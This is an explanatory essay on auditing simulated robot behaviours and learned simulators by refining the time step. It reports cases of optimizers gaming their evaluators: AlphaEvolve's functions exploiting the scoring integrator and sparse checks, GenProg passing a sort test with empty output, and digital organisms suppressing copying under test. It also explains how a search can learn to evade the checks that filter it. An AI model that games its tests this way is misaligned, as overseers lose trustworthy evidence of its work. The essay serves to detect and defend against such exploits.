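For example, a thin fingertip, treated as a point, moves at 2 m/s across a row of bars that are 4 mm thick, with centres 1 cm apart. It moves 2 cm per step with a 10 ms step and 1 cm with a 5 ms step. If it starts in the middle of a gap, it is in the middle of a gap at every step in both runs, so it passes through the whole row. Any speed within 3% of 2 m/s is enough to clear ten bars. With a step of 3.33 ms, the fingertip is inside a bar after the first step.

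The test misses the pattern because both step sizes are whole multiples of its period, h/2. The same can happen with other ratios. If the larger step h is p/q times the smaller one, with p and q whole numbers in lowest terms, both are multiples of h/p, and the rate 1 − cos(2πpt/h) is zero at every step of both runs. The larger p is, the faster the pattern has to vary. For example, steps of 5, 2.5 and 1.25 ms all miss a pattern that repeats every 1.25 ms, or 800 times per second. Dividing the original 5 ms step by 3 and by 5 instead gives steps of 5, 1.67 and 1 ms, and a pattern has to repeat 3,000 times per second to be missed at all three. The two reruns then take 8 times as long as the original run instead of 6, and the simple formula for the order of accuracy no longer applies, because the ratio between neighbouring steps isn't constant.

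If the ratio is irrational, no period fits both steps. Let the smaller step be h/r. For the rate above, the average that Euler calculates over n steps differs from the true value of 1 by at most

1 / (n · |sin(2π/r)|)

For r = √2, this is about 1% after 100 steps. The bound is useless only when the sine is zero or nearly zero, which for refinement ratios above 1 happens only near r = 2. If the auditor draws r at random between 1.5 and 3, they have about a 0.8% chance of missing more than half of the change over 100 steps.

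Randomness matters because, for any fixed list of reading times, some rate is zero at all of them but not in between. In principle, an optimizer that always runs with the same step sizes could find one. Protection is stronger if the program reads the rate at a random moment within each step instead of at its start. The expected value of h times the reading then equals the true change over the step, however the rate varies within it. Individual results scatter, in this example by about 7% over 100 steps. In a physics engine the rate also depends on the state, so this equality is only approximate.

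An integrator with error control can make the same mistake. Step-doubling compares one step of h with two of h/2, which is the pair that fails here. The error estimate is zero, so the program accepts the step and tries a longer one. If it limits growth to a factor of five, as Kurtz and Castro's integrator does, the next attempt compares steps of 5h and 2.5h. Both are multiples of h/2, so the estimate is again zero. Tightening the tolerance doesn't help, because zero is below any tolerance, but starting with a slightly different first step would expose the error. Some integrators instead compare a fourth-order and a fifth-order answer, sampling several unevenly spaced points within each step, so they would detect the error in this particular pattern.

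A policy that decides 50 times per second can't produce an 800 Hz pattern on its own, so the pattern would have to come from the geometry, as with the bars, or from a fast low-level controller. There is no documented case in which an optimized robot behaviour wrongly passed a refinement test this way, but there is one for numerical integration, which is the same calculation without the robot.

### Functions that fooled the integrator

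Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In AlphaEvolve, language models repeatedly rewrite programs, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the better ones become the starting point for further rewrites.

One problem given to AlphaEvolve was to find a function f that overlaps strongly with a shifted copy of itself. The score is the smallest overlap over all shifts between 0 and 1, divided by the square of the total area under f. Mathematicians had already proved that the score can't exceed 0.411. When AlphaEvolve could propose any function, it always produced a highly irregular one that exploited the numerical integration in the scoring program and got an impossibly high score.

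Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried again, they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. The overlap is then a finite sum that changes linearly between neighbouring multiples of the step width, so the program can find its minimum exactly, with no integration error to exploit. The same restriction had worked on the related problems, where the system improved all the previous bounds.

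They also report that the system exploited checks that tested a condition such as "this function is never negative" at only a finite number of points. For example, the function −sin²(10πx) would pass a check at the multiples of 0.1, where it is zero, even though it is negative everywhere else.

A finer grid would expose this function, but a search run against that grid could find another function that dips between its points.

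### When the test is part of the search

A pass is evidence to the extent that exploits pass less often than sound behaviour does. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of an exploit after a pass = odds before · P(pass | exploit) / P(pass | sound)

Suppose 10% of winning behaviours are exploits, and that exploits pass the test 10% of the time while sound behaviours pass 95% of the time. Before the test, the odds that a winning behaviour is an exploit are 1 to 9. After a pass, the odds are (1/9) × (0.10/0.95) ≈ 0.012, so the probability of an exploit falls from 10% to about 1.2%.

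Suppose training also penalizes the optimizer whenever its score changes at a smaller time step, and exploits then pass 95% of the time, just as genuine behaviour does. The likelihood ratio is now 1, so a pass doesn't change the probability that the behaviour is an exploit.

Filtering a fixed set of finished behaviours is less harmful. Removing everything that fails cuts the share of exploits from 10% to 1.2%. But repeating the test at the same settings adds no further evidence, because every survivor passes again.

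The problem gets worse when the search continues until a candidate passes. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit, one exploit in 100 doesn't depend on the time step, and the test catches every exploit that does. Suppose also that every exploit outscores every sound behaviour. The table shows the chance that the top-scoring candidate is an exploit.

| Candidates tried | No test | Only candidates that pass |
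|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The winner always passes in the last column, by construction. A pass is reassuring after 30,000 candidates but uninformative after ten million, so an audit report should include the number of candidates the test had already rejected. The figures are invented and assume random candidates. A real optimizer builds on its partial successes, so it would probably need fewer.

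Optimizers have, in well-documented cases, satisfied a test without doing what it was meant to check. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolution and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. One task was to repair a sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's solution always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted.

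### Organisms that stopped copying themselves under test

The case closest to a refinement test comes from Charles Ofria's work with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. He wanted to study how they adapt to high mutation rates, without also selecting for faster copying. So after each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

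Copying rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, which differed from those in the main environment. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever those inputs appeared, so the test underestimated how fast they copied themselves in the main environment.

He then gave the test environment inputs from the same random distribution as the main one. This helped, but copying rates continued to improve. The organisms now performed the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test. Ofria finally solved this by tracking copying rates along each line of descent as the organisms ran, and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

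Selection removed the organisms whose speed showed in the test and left the others, so no organism needed to detect, in any richer sense, that it was being tested.

A policy could do the same in a refinement test if its inputs reveal the step size. An earlier section described a simulator that divides each impulse by the step size, which makes the contact forces larger at finer steps. A policy with those forces as input could use the coarse step's errors when the forces are small and walk normally when they are large. This is only a possibility, and the force averaging suggested in that section would also guard against it.

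An auditor can catch random behaviour in a simulator more easily than Ofria could, because the auditor can repeat the run. A behaviour that uses an exploit in half of its episodes has a 1 in 2 chance of passing one rerun, but about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten.

### Checks the search has not seen

The table sets out how much each further check can add, and which of these exploits are on record.

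| Source of the score | Evidence so far | Unused step sizes | Record of gaps and energy | Real hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gliding | Effect measured, exploit only possible | No change | Shows a force across a gap | Score drops |
| Wrong friction, missing collisions | Exploits of similar model errors on record | No change | Often normal | Score drops |
| Error pattern that fits the step | On record for integrals, only possible for robots | Score changes if the sizes are unrelated | May look normal | Score drops |
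| Faulty score, such as a fall that counts as walking | On record | No change | Normal | Score holds |

Testing at another step size helps only if the optimizer has not used that size. If the search filtered candidates at 5, 2.5 and 1.25 ms, the auditor can test at 1.67 ms, and should choose that value after the search has ended. This catches behaviour tuned to those three step sizes, but does not detect gliding or wrong friction.

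A second engine can expose some of those modelling errors, within the limits described earlier, but the search must not use it either. In the humanoid study that trains a second policy in MuJoCo, success in that engine is a training result, so it can't serve as an independent check.

In mathematics, a check that played no part in the search can be stronger, because a proof can sometimes rule out numerical error. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search for a better upper bound on how fast the work of multiplying large matrices has to grow with their size. AlphaEvolve rewrote the optimization program, which calculated with ordinary rounded numbers. A separate program then converted the final solution to exact fractions, recalculated everything, and rounded every logarithm in the direction that could only weaken the claim,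 so the final bound can't depend on a numerical error that helped the search.

Running a physics simulation at a very small step can't correct a wrong formula, and neither can exact arithmetic. *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (2026), a proof about a simple model of a neural network, used interval arithmetic, which carries a guaranteed range for every number instead of a rounded value. The software "guarantees the arithmetic, not the formulas", as the paper puts it, and it missed both a faulty formula that made the ranges too narrow and a plus sign that should have been a minus. Independent calculations by other methods exposed both mistakes.

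### Looking for gaps, overlaps and energy

An auditor can also examine the recorded motion. If a body is gliding, the record shows a contact force while the surfaces are still apart. If the floor is too soft, bodies penetrate it deeply. To find missing collisions, a separate program can check the recorded positions for overlapping bodies, including pairs that the simulator ignores.

These checks also miss some exploits. Incorrect friction produces no gap, overlap or unexplained energy, and the ball on the undamped floor conserves energy perfectly.

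An optimizer can also learn to evade them. SimuGuard scales its threshold for sudden velocity changes with the time step, so the threshold is equivalent to an acceleration of about 88 m/s², nine times that of gravity. That limit makes sense for catching accidental ejections, but if training penalized every flagged event, the optimizer could still repeatedly use false pushes just below it. The audit after training should therefore use different measurements from the training penalty.

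### Randomizing the step in training

Another response is to vary the physics step between training episodes while keeping the control step fixed. A behaviour that exploits the errors of one step size then loses its advantage in episodes that use another. Varying the step also makes the policy less sensitive to step size in general, which should make a refinement test easier to interpret. If equal shares of episodes use steps of 5, 2.5 and 1.25 ms, training takes about 2.3 times as many physics steps as it would at 5 ms alone.

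The benefit depends on how the optimizer combines the scores from different step sizes. Over the four step sizes tried in the second section, the falling ball's bounce from 0.925 m averages 3.6 m, more than three times what any permitted release height could give without numerical error. An optimizer that maximizes the average would therefore still choose the exploit, because one very large false score outweighs three ordinary ones. The median is only 0.99 m, so maximizing it would not favour the exploit in this way. Using the worst score also protects against large false gains, but it can penalize good behaviour. For example, the release from 1.045 m would score at most 0.45 m, its result at the coarsest step.

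Once training randomizes the step size, the step sizes in the training range are no longer independent test conditions, so a pass at 2.5 ms after training at 2.5 ms is weak evidence. The auditor needs step sizes outside the range, preferably finer ones. The exploits that survive randomization will also disproportionately be ones that don't depend on the step size. In the gliding example, the box's height above the floor varies only from 11.25 to 15 mm as the step varies from 1.25 to 5 ms, so the box clears the 8 mm ridges in every training episode.

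In simulators where the time step also sets the stiffness of joints or contacts, randomizing the step varies the modelled physics too. That may be useful because it makes the policy more tolerant of stiffness errors, but it becomes unclear which kind of variation helped. These benefits and risks follow from the arithmetic, not from an experiment that compared training with fixed and randomized steps.

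### Trials on a real robot

Testing on hardware is the only check here that doesn't rely on the simulator's equations. A few trials are enough when an exploit fails most of the time on the robot. Suppose a behaviour succeeds 90% of the time in simulation but only 20% of the time on the robot because it relied on a false contact. The chance of at least four successes in five robot trials is then 0.7%, compared with 92% if the simulated rate were right. Smaller drops in success rate need many more trials to detect.

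Selection can also weaken this check, though more slowly, because each trial takes time and may damage the robot. If engineers try twenty behaviours on the robot and report the best, that behaviour needs a fresh set of trials. Some results can't be tested on hardware, such as Sims's swimming creatures, which exist only in simulation. Hardware trials must also include the conditions that matter. A box that glides over ridges in simulation will slide just as well on a real floor without ridges, so a trial there wouldn't show whether it can cross them.

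## Can a learned simulator be tested by refining its time step?

Some robotics groups replace the physics equations with a neural network trained on recorded motion. Whether an auditor can refine such a simulator depends on what the network learned. One design takes the present state x and action u and returns the state a fixed interval Δt later:

x(t + Δt) = F(x(t), u(t))

The interval is the spacing of the training data, and F has no input for changing it. Running the network twice gives the state after 2Δt, not a finer calculation of the state after Δt, so the auditor has no smaller step to run. The other design learns a rate of change,

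dx/dt = f(x, u)

and an integrator advances the state in steps of any length. Researchers call this a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE. The auditor can shrink its step, but the results need a different reading, because training usually fits the rate through an integrator with a particular step size.

### Networks that need their solver's errors

In *ResNet After All?* (2020), Ott, Katiyar and colleagues tested neural ODEs that classify points or images. Each model learns a rate of change that moves an input along a path for one unit of time, and a simple classifier then assigns a class based on the end point. They trained each model with one integrator and step size, then ran it with steps between half and twice that size. They also took the models trained with explicit Euler and ran them with two more accurate integrators, midpoint and fourth-order Runge–Kutta.

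When models were tested at the step size used in training, their accuracy did not clearly depend on that step size, so the ordinary test score did not reveal a problem. But the accuracy of models trained with coarse steps dropped sharply when they were run with a more accurate solver.

One cause was clear in a task with three concentric rings, where the inner and outer rings belong to the same class. A model trained with steps of 1/2 separated the classes by making their paths cross. Exact solutions of the model's equation never cross, because each state determines everything that follows. With steps of 1/4, the crossings disappeared and the classifier failed. The other cause doesn't require crossings. Errors from many steps add up in a consistent direction, and the classifier adapts to the shifted end points. Both are discretization exploits that the network learned in training.

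Below a critical step size, accuracy no longer depended on the test solver, provided that solver was at least as accurate as the one used in training. The critical point was between 17 and 33 evaluations of the network per training iteration on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and between 65 and 129 on the rings. An earlier version of the paper, *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (2020), reports a critical point between 9 and 16 for handwritten digits. A step size that is small enough for one task may therefore be too large for another.

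Ott and colleagues also use a refinement test during training. Every 50 iterations, their program compares the model's accuracy under the training solver with its accuracy under a more accurate solver. If the two differ by more than 10 percentage points, the program halves the step, and otherwise it lengthens the step by 10%. This was about as accurate as searching over fixed step sizes (55.0% against 54.7% on CIFAR-10, with a deliberately simple model). The step size oscillated because whenever it grew too long, the network adapted to the solver's errors again.

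### A learned oscillator that is right only at the coarse step

In *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics*, Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (2022) turned time-step refinement into a convergence test for learned physics models. The tester runs the trained model at many step sizes, both larger and smaller than the training step, and measures the error against recorded data at each one. The model passes if its error at very small steps is about as low as at the training step. The error doesn't have to reach zero, since the learned rate of change is never perfect.

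Their simplest example is an oscillator with x′ = y and y′ = −x, sampled every 0.1 s. They trained one model with explicit Euler and one with fourth-order Runge–Kutta. The Euler model had a very low error at 0.1 s and a much higher error at all other step sizes, including smaller ones. The Runge–Kutta model's error fell as the step shrank and then levelled off.

The cause can be worked out by hand. Explicit Euler adds energy to an oscillator, as an earlier section showed. To match the recorded motion at 0.1 s, the Euler model has to learn a rate that removes the same amount:

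x′ = −0.04996x + 0.99833y

y′ = −0.99833x − 0.04996y

The terms with 0.04996 add false damping of about 5% per second. The table shows the calculated amplitude after 10 s, starting from 1. The true amplitude stays at 1.

| Step | Euler with the true equations | Euler with the learned rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.645 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 s | 1.284 | 0.779 |
| 0.01 s | 1.051 | 0.638 |
| 0.001 s | 1.005 | 0.610 |

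If the score were the amplitude, an auditor would see it fall steadily as the time step shrinks and suspect an exploit, even though the largest step gives the correct result. Shrinking the step removes an integration error that was cancelling an error in the learned rate.

Training with a fourth-order rule nearly avoids the problem. By the same calculation, the learned rate for this oscillator is wrong by less than one part in a million. Krishnapriyan and colleagues prove for a single linear equation that the error in the learned rate is at most c·Δtᵖ plus the ordinary training error, where p is the order of the integrator used in training and c is a constant.

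The same pattern appeared in four other systems: two pendulum models, a predator–prey model and a swirling fluid. The Euler models failed and the Runge–Kutta models passed, although each pair used the same network architecture. SINDy, which fits a short formula to data instead of using a neural network, also failed the test when it estimated rates of change from two neighbouring points and passed when it used a fourth-order estimate.

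An auditor should therefore run the convergence test on the model, using recorded motion, before re-simulating any behaviour found in it at a smaller time step. If the model fails, a lower score at the smaller step isn't evidence that the behaviour exploits numerical errors. Krishnapriyan and colleagues say that passing shows the model learned some continuous dynamics, but not necessarily the true ones, and they restrict the test to systems that are neither chaotic nor extremely stiff. None of their five systems has impacts, which cause most of the trouble in simulating robots.

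### What work since 2025 has added

The problem also affects networks with physical structure built in. *Port-Hamiltonian* networks describe a system by the energy it stores, exchanges and loses. *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks with Output Error Noise Models* (2025) trained them on data sampled every 0.1 s and tested them at faster sampling rates. The model trained with Euler integration gave acceptable results only when run with Euler at the original 0.1 s step. Switching it to fourth-order Runge–Kutta didn't help, because the network had learned to compensate for Euler's errors.

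*Physics-Informed Time-Integrated DeepONet* (2025) trained a model to predict rates of change for partial differential equations, then varied the Euler step over several orders of magnitude without retraining. Once the step was small enough, the error came mainly from the predicted rates. Making the step even smaller can't reduce or measure that error, so the auditor needs data the model hasn't seen.

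In *Unlocking Temporal Generalization in Hamiltonian Video Dynamics Models* (2026), a model trained at a step of 0.4 drifted out of phase when predicting frames 1.5 apart. Dividing that interval into four steps of 0.375 restored the correct motion, which suggests that the integrator caused the drift. But a network that had learned to compensate for the integrator's errors at 0.4 would recover in the same way, so this recovery doesn't by itself show that the learned rate of change is right.

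A learned part inside a conventional solver can have a weaker form of the same dependence. *Deep Learning of Solver-Aware Turbulence Closures from Nudged LES Dynamics* (2026) trained a correction for coarse fluid simulations with one time integrator and ran it with others. The simulations stayed stable and mostly accurate, though errors were somewhat larger with the lower-order integrators.

*Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) proves that for any desired accuracy, there is a network and a step size below which the network's trajectory stays within that accuracy. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network, and the paper warns that a learned system may overfit the time step used in training.

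### A simulated robot that almost never fell

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined the Robotic World Model, a published simulator for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The simulator is a network with a built-in time step. It predicts the state 20 ms ahead from the last 32 states and joint commands. The robot's policy also decides every 20 ms, so the simulator's step and the control step are the same. A policy trains on the network's own predictions, which researchers call imagined motion, 100 steps at a time.

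Singh, an independent researcher, rebuilt the network and checked that its outputs, losses and gradients matched the released code exactly. He then trained copies on the only released data, 200 s of simulated walking, holding out some episodes. Copies trained on their own predictions were accurate on the held-out episodes, with joint angles off by 3.4 degrees after 2 s.

He trained policies inside three rebuilt simulators and ran them in his hand-built MuJoCo model of the robot. At most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes, or about one, ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 MuJoCo episodes. Their imagined scores were between 3.79 and 5.13, whereas a policy trained in the released network scored 2.07 and fell in 10% of its MuJoCo episodes. The policy released by the network's developers fell only once in 80 MuJoCo episodes, so the physics model was not simply too hard to walk in.

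Much of this is due to the recording, which has no falls in its 10,000 rows, so the part of the network that predicts the end of an episode had no example to learn from. When Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the true motion leading up to a real fall, they predicted it within 0.2 s in at most 12% of cases. The failed policies' states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' policy.

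Refining the time step could not have exposed this fault. The network can only take 20 ms steps. Even if it had learned a rate of change, which can be integrated at smaller steps, a rate fitted only to steady walking would be no better at predicting falls at 1 ms than at 20 ms, so all the runs could show the robot staying up. This is a modelling error, like the wrong friction coefficient in the previous section.

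Feeding a fixed-step network more finely spaced data doesn't help either. *Learning the Constitutive Behavior of Materials via Neural Operators and Causal Attention* (2026) trained several networks to predict stress in a material from its deformation, with 50 points along each path. When the same paths were sampled more finely, the errors of the recurrent and feed-forward networks grew, because their predictions depended on the time step used in training. A neural operator, a network that maps whole curves to whole curves, kept roughly the same error. The auditor could instead train a second network on data recorded every 10 ms, but its weights would differ too, so a change in score couldn't be attributed to the step alone.

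### More steps instead of smaller ones

An auditor who can't use a smaller time step can instead run the network for longer and compare it with recordings. Across 57 simulators that Singh trained, those with lower error after one step tended to have higher error after 100 steps (a rank correlation of −0.50). A network that always receives the true previous state in training never sees inputs that contain its own errors, so it can be accurate for one step and drift badly later.

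Longer predictions still follow recorded commands, whereas a policy under training chooses its own. To test whether more data would help, Singh generated 6 million transitions in MuJoCo and trained new simulators on them. The table gives each simulator's errors on held-out MuJoCo data, in standard deviations of each quantity, and how often the developers' policy fell when he ran it in that simulator.

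| Simulator | Error, 1 step | Error, 100 steps | Error, 368 steps | Falls inside the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released network | 0.122 | 0.354 | 0.718 | 0% |
| Trained on 6 million transitions | 0.101 | 0.393 | 5.878 | 23% |
| Same data, trained twice as long | 0.087 | 0.280 | 1.616 | 39% |

The last simulator was more accurate than the released network at 1 and 100 steps, yet a policy known to walk fell in 39% of its episodes in that simulator. Singh traces part of the problem to his choices of scaling and training length. He then fine-tuned the released network on MuJoCo data and tested 18 of the resulting copies. All 18 had lower errors than the original at 1 and 8 steps, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk.

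### Checks inside the network

Two checks need no recording of what should happen next. One measures how fast the gap between two nearly identical runs of the network grows under the same commands, as Young and Pugeault did for trained policies. This growth rate flagged networks trained to predict only one step ahead. But a simulator can damp its errors and still settle on a wrong state. Of 17 simulators whose predictions after 100 steps were worse than assuming no change, 15 had a growth rate of zero or below.

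The other check compares the predicted change in each joint angle with the predicted joint speed. It is the closest thing to a test of integration that a fixed-step network allows. Ranking 97 simulators by this mismatch gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their error after 100 steps (0.95), though the match was weaker when a policy chose the commands (0.83). The check misses predictions that are wrong but consistent, such as a robot that glides smoothly through a fall, and it did no better than chance at detecting individual bad steps. Forcing the angles to follow the speeds multiplied the error by 2.3, because the relation holds only approximately over 20 ms.

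Many learned simulators also have several output heads and use the disagreement among them to estimate uncertainty. In the released network, disagreement ranked the errors at 100 steps well (0.90) but greatly understated their size. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. The heads share 89% of their parameters, so they can all make the same mistake. Adding five heads and a penalty for disagreement to a rebuilt simulator didn't solve the problem either: one policy stood still and another fell in every MuJoCo episode.

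### Policies as test instruments

Running a trusted policy inside the simulator, as in the last column of the table, tests the network while it responds to its own predictions. Across the released network and its 18 fine-tuned copies, two measures from this test ranked the simulators by how well their policies walked in MuJoCo, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.79. This evidence is preliminary because it comes from a secondary analysis, and Singh's primary comparisons of the other checks were inconclusive. He also warns that the test may measure only how far each copy has moved from the network in which the trusted policy learned to walk. The test also needs a policy that already works, and a good walker visits few of the strange states that an optimizer tries.

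An auditor can cover some of those states by replaying the moments before known falls, as Singh did. This requires recordings of falls and can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody has recorded.

The most direct substitute is to run the newly trained policy in a separate physics simulator. This detected the failure in Singh's rebuilt simulators, but the check's reliability depends on how accurate the separate simulator's physics is. Singh fitted his MuJoCo model to the same recording as the networks. When he replayed recorded commands in it, its predictions after 100 steps were worse than assuming no change. He tested nothing on a real robot, and the study covers one gait on flat ground.

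The separate simulator makes a refinement test possible again. Singh's MuJoCo model has the same physics step and control step as the football-playing humanoid, so an auditor could refine it in the same way and see whether the policies still fall. This would test whether the falls come from numerical error in MuJoCo, but it would not test the learned simulator's own 20 ms step.
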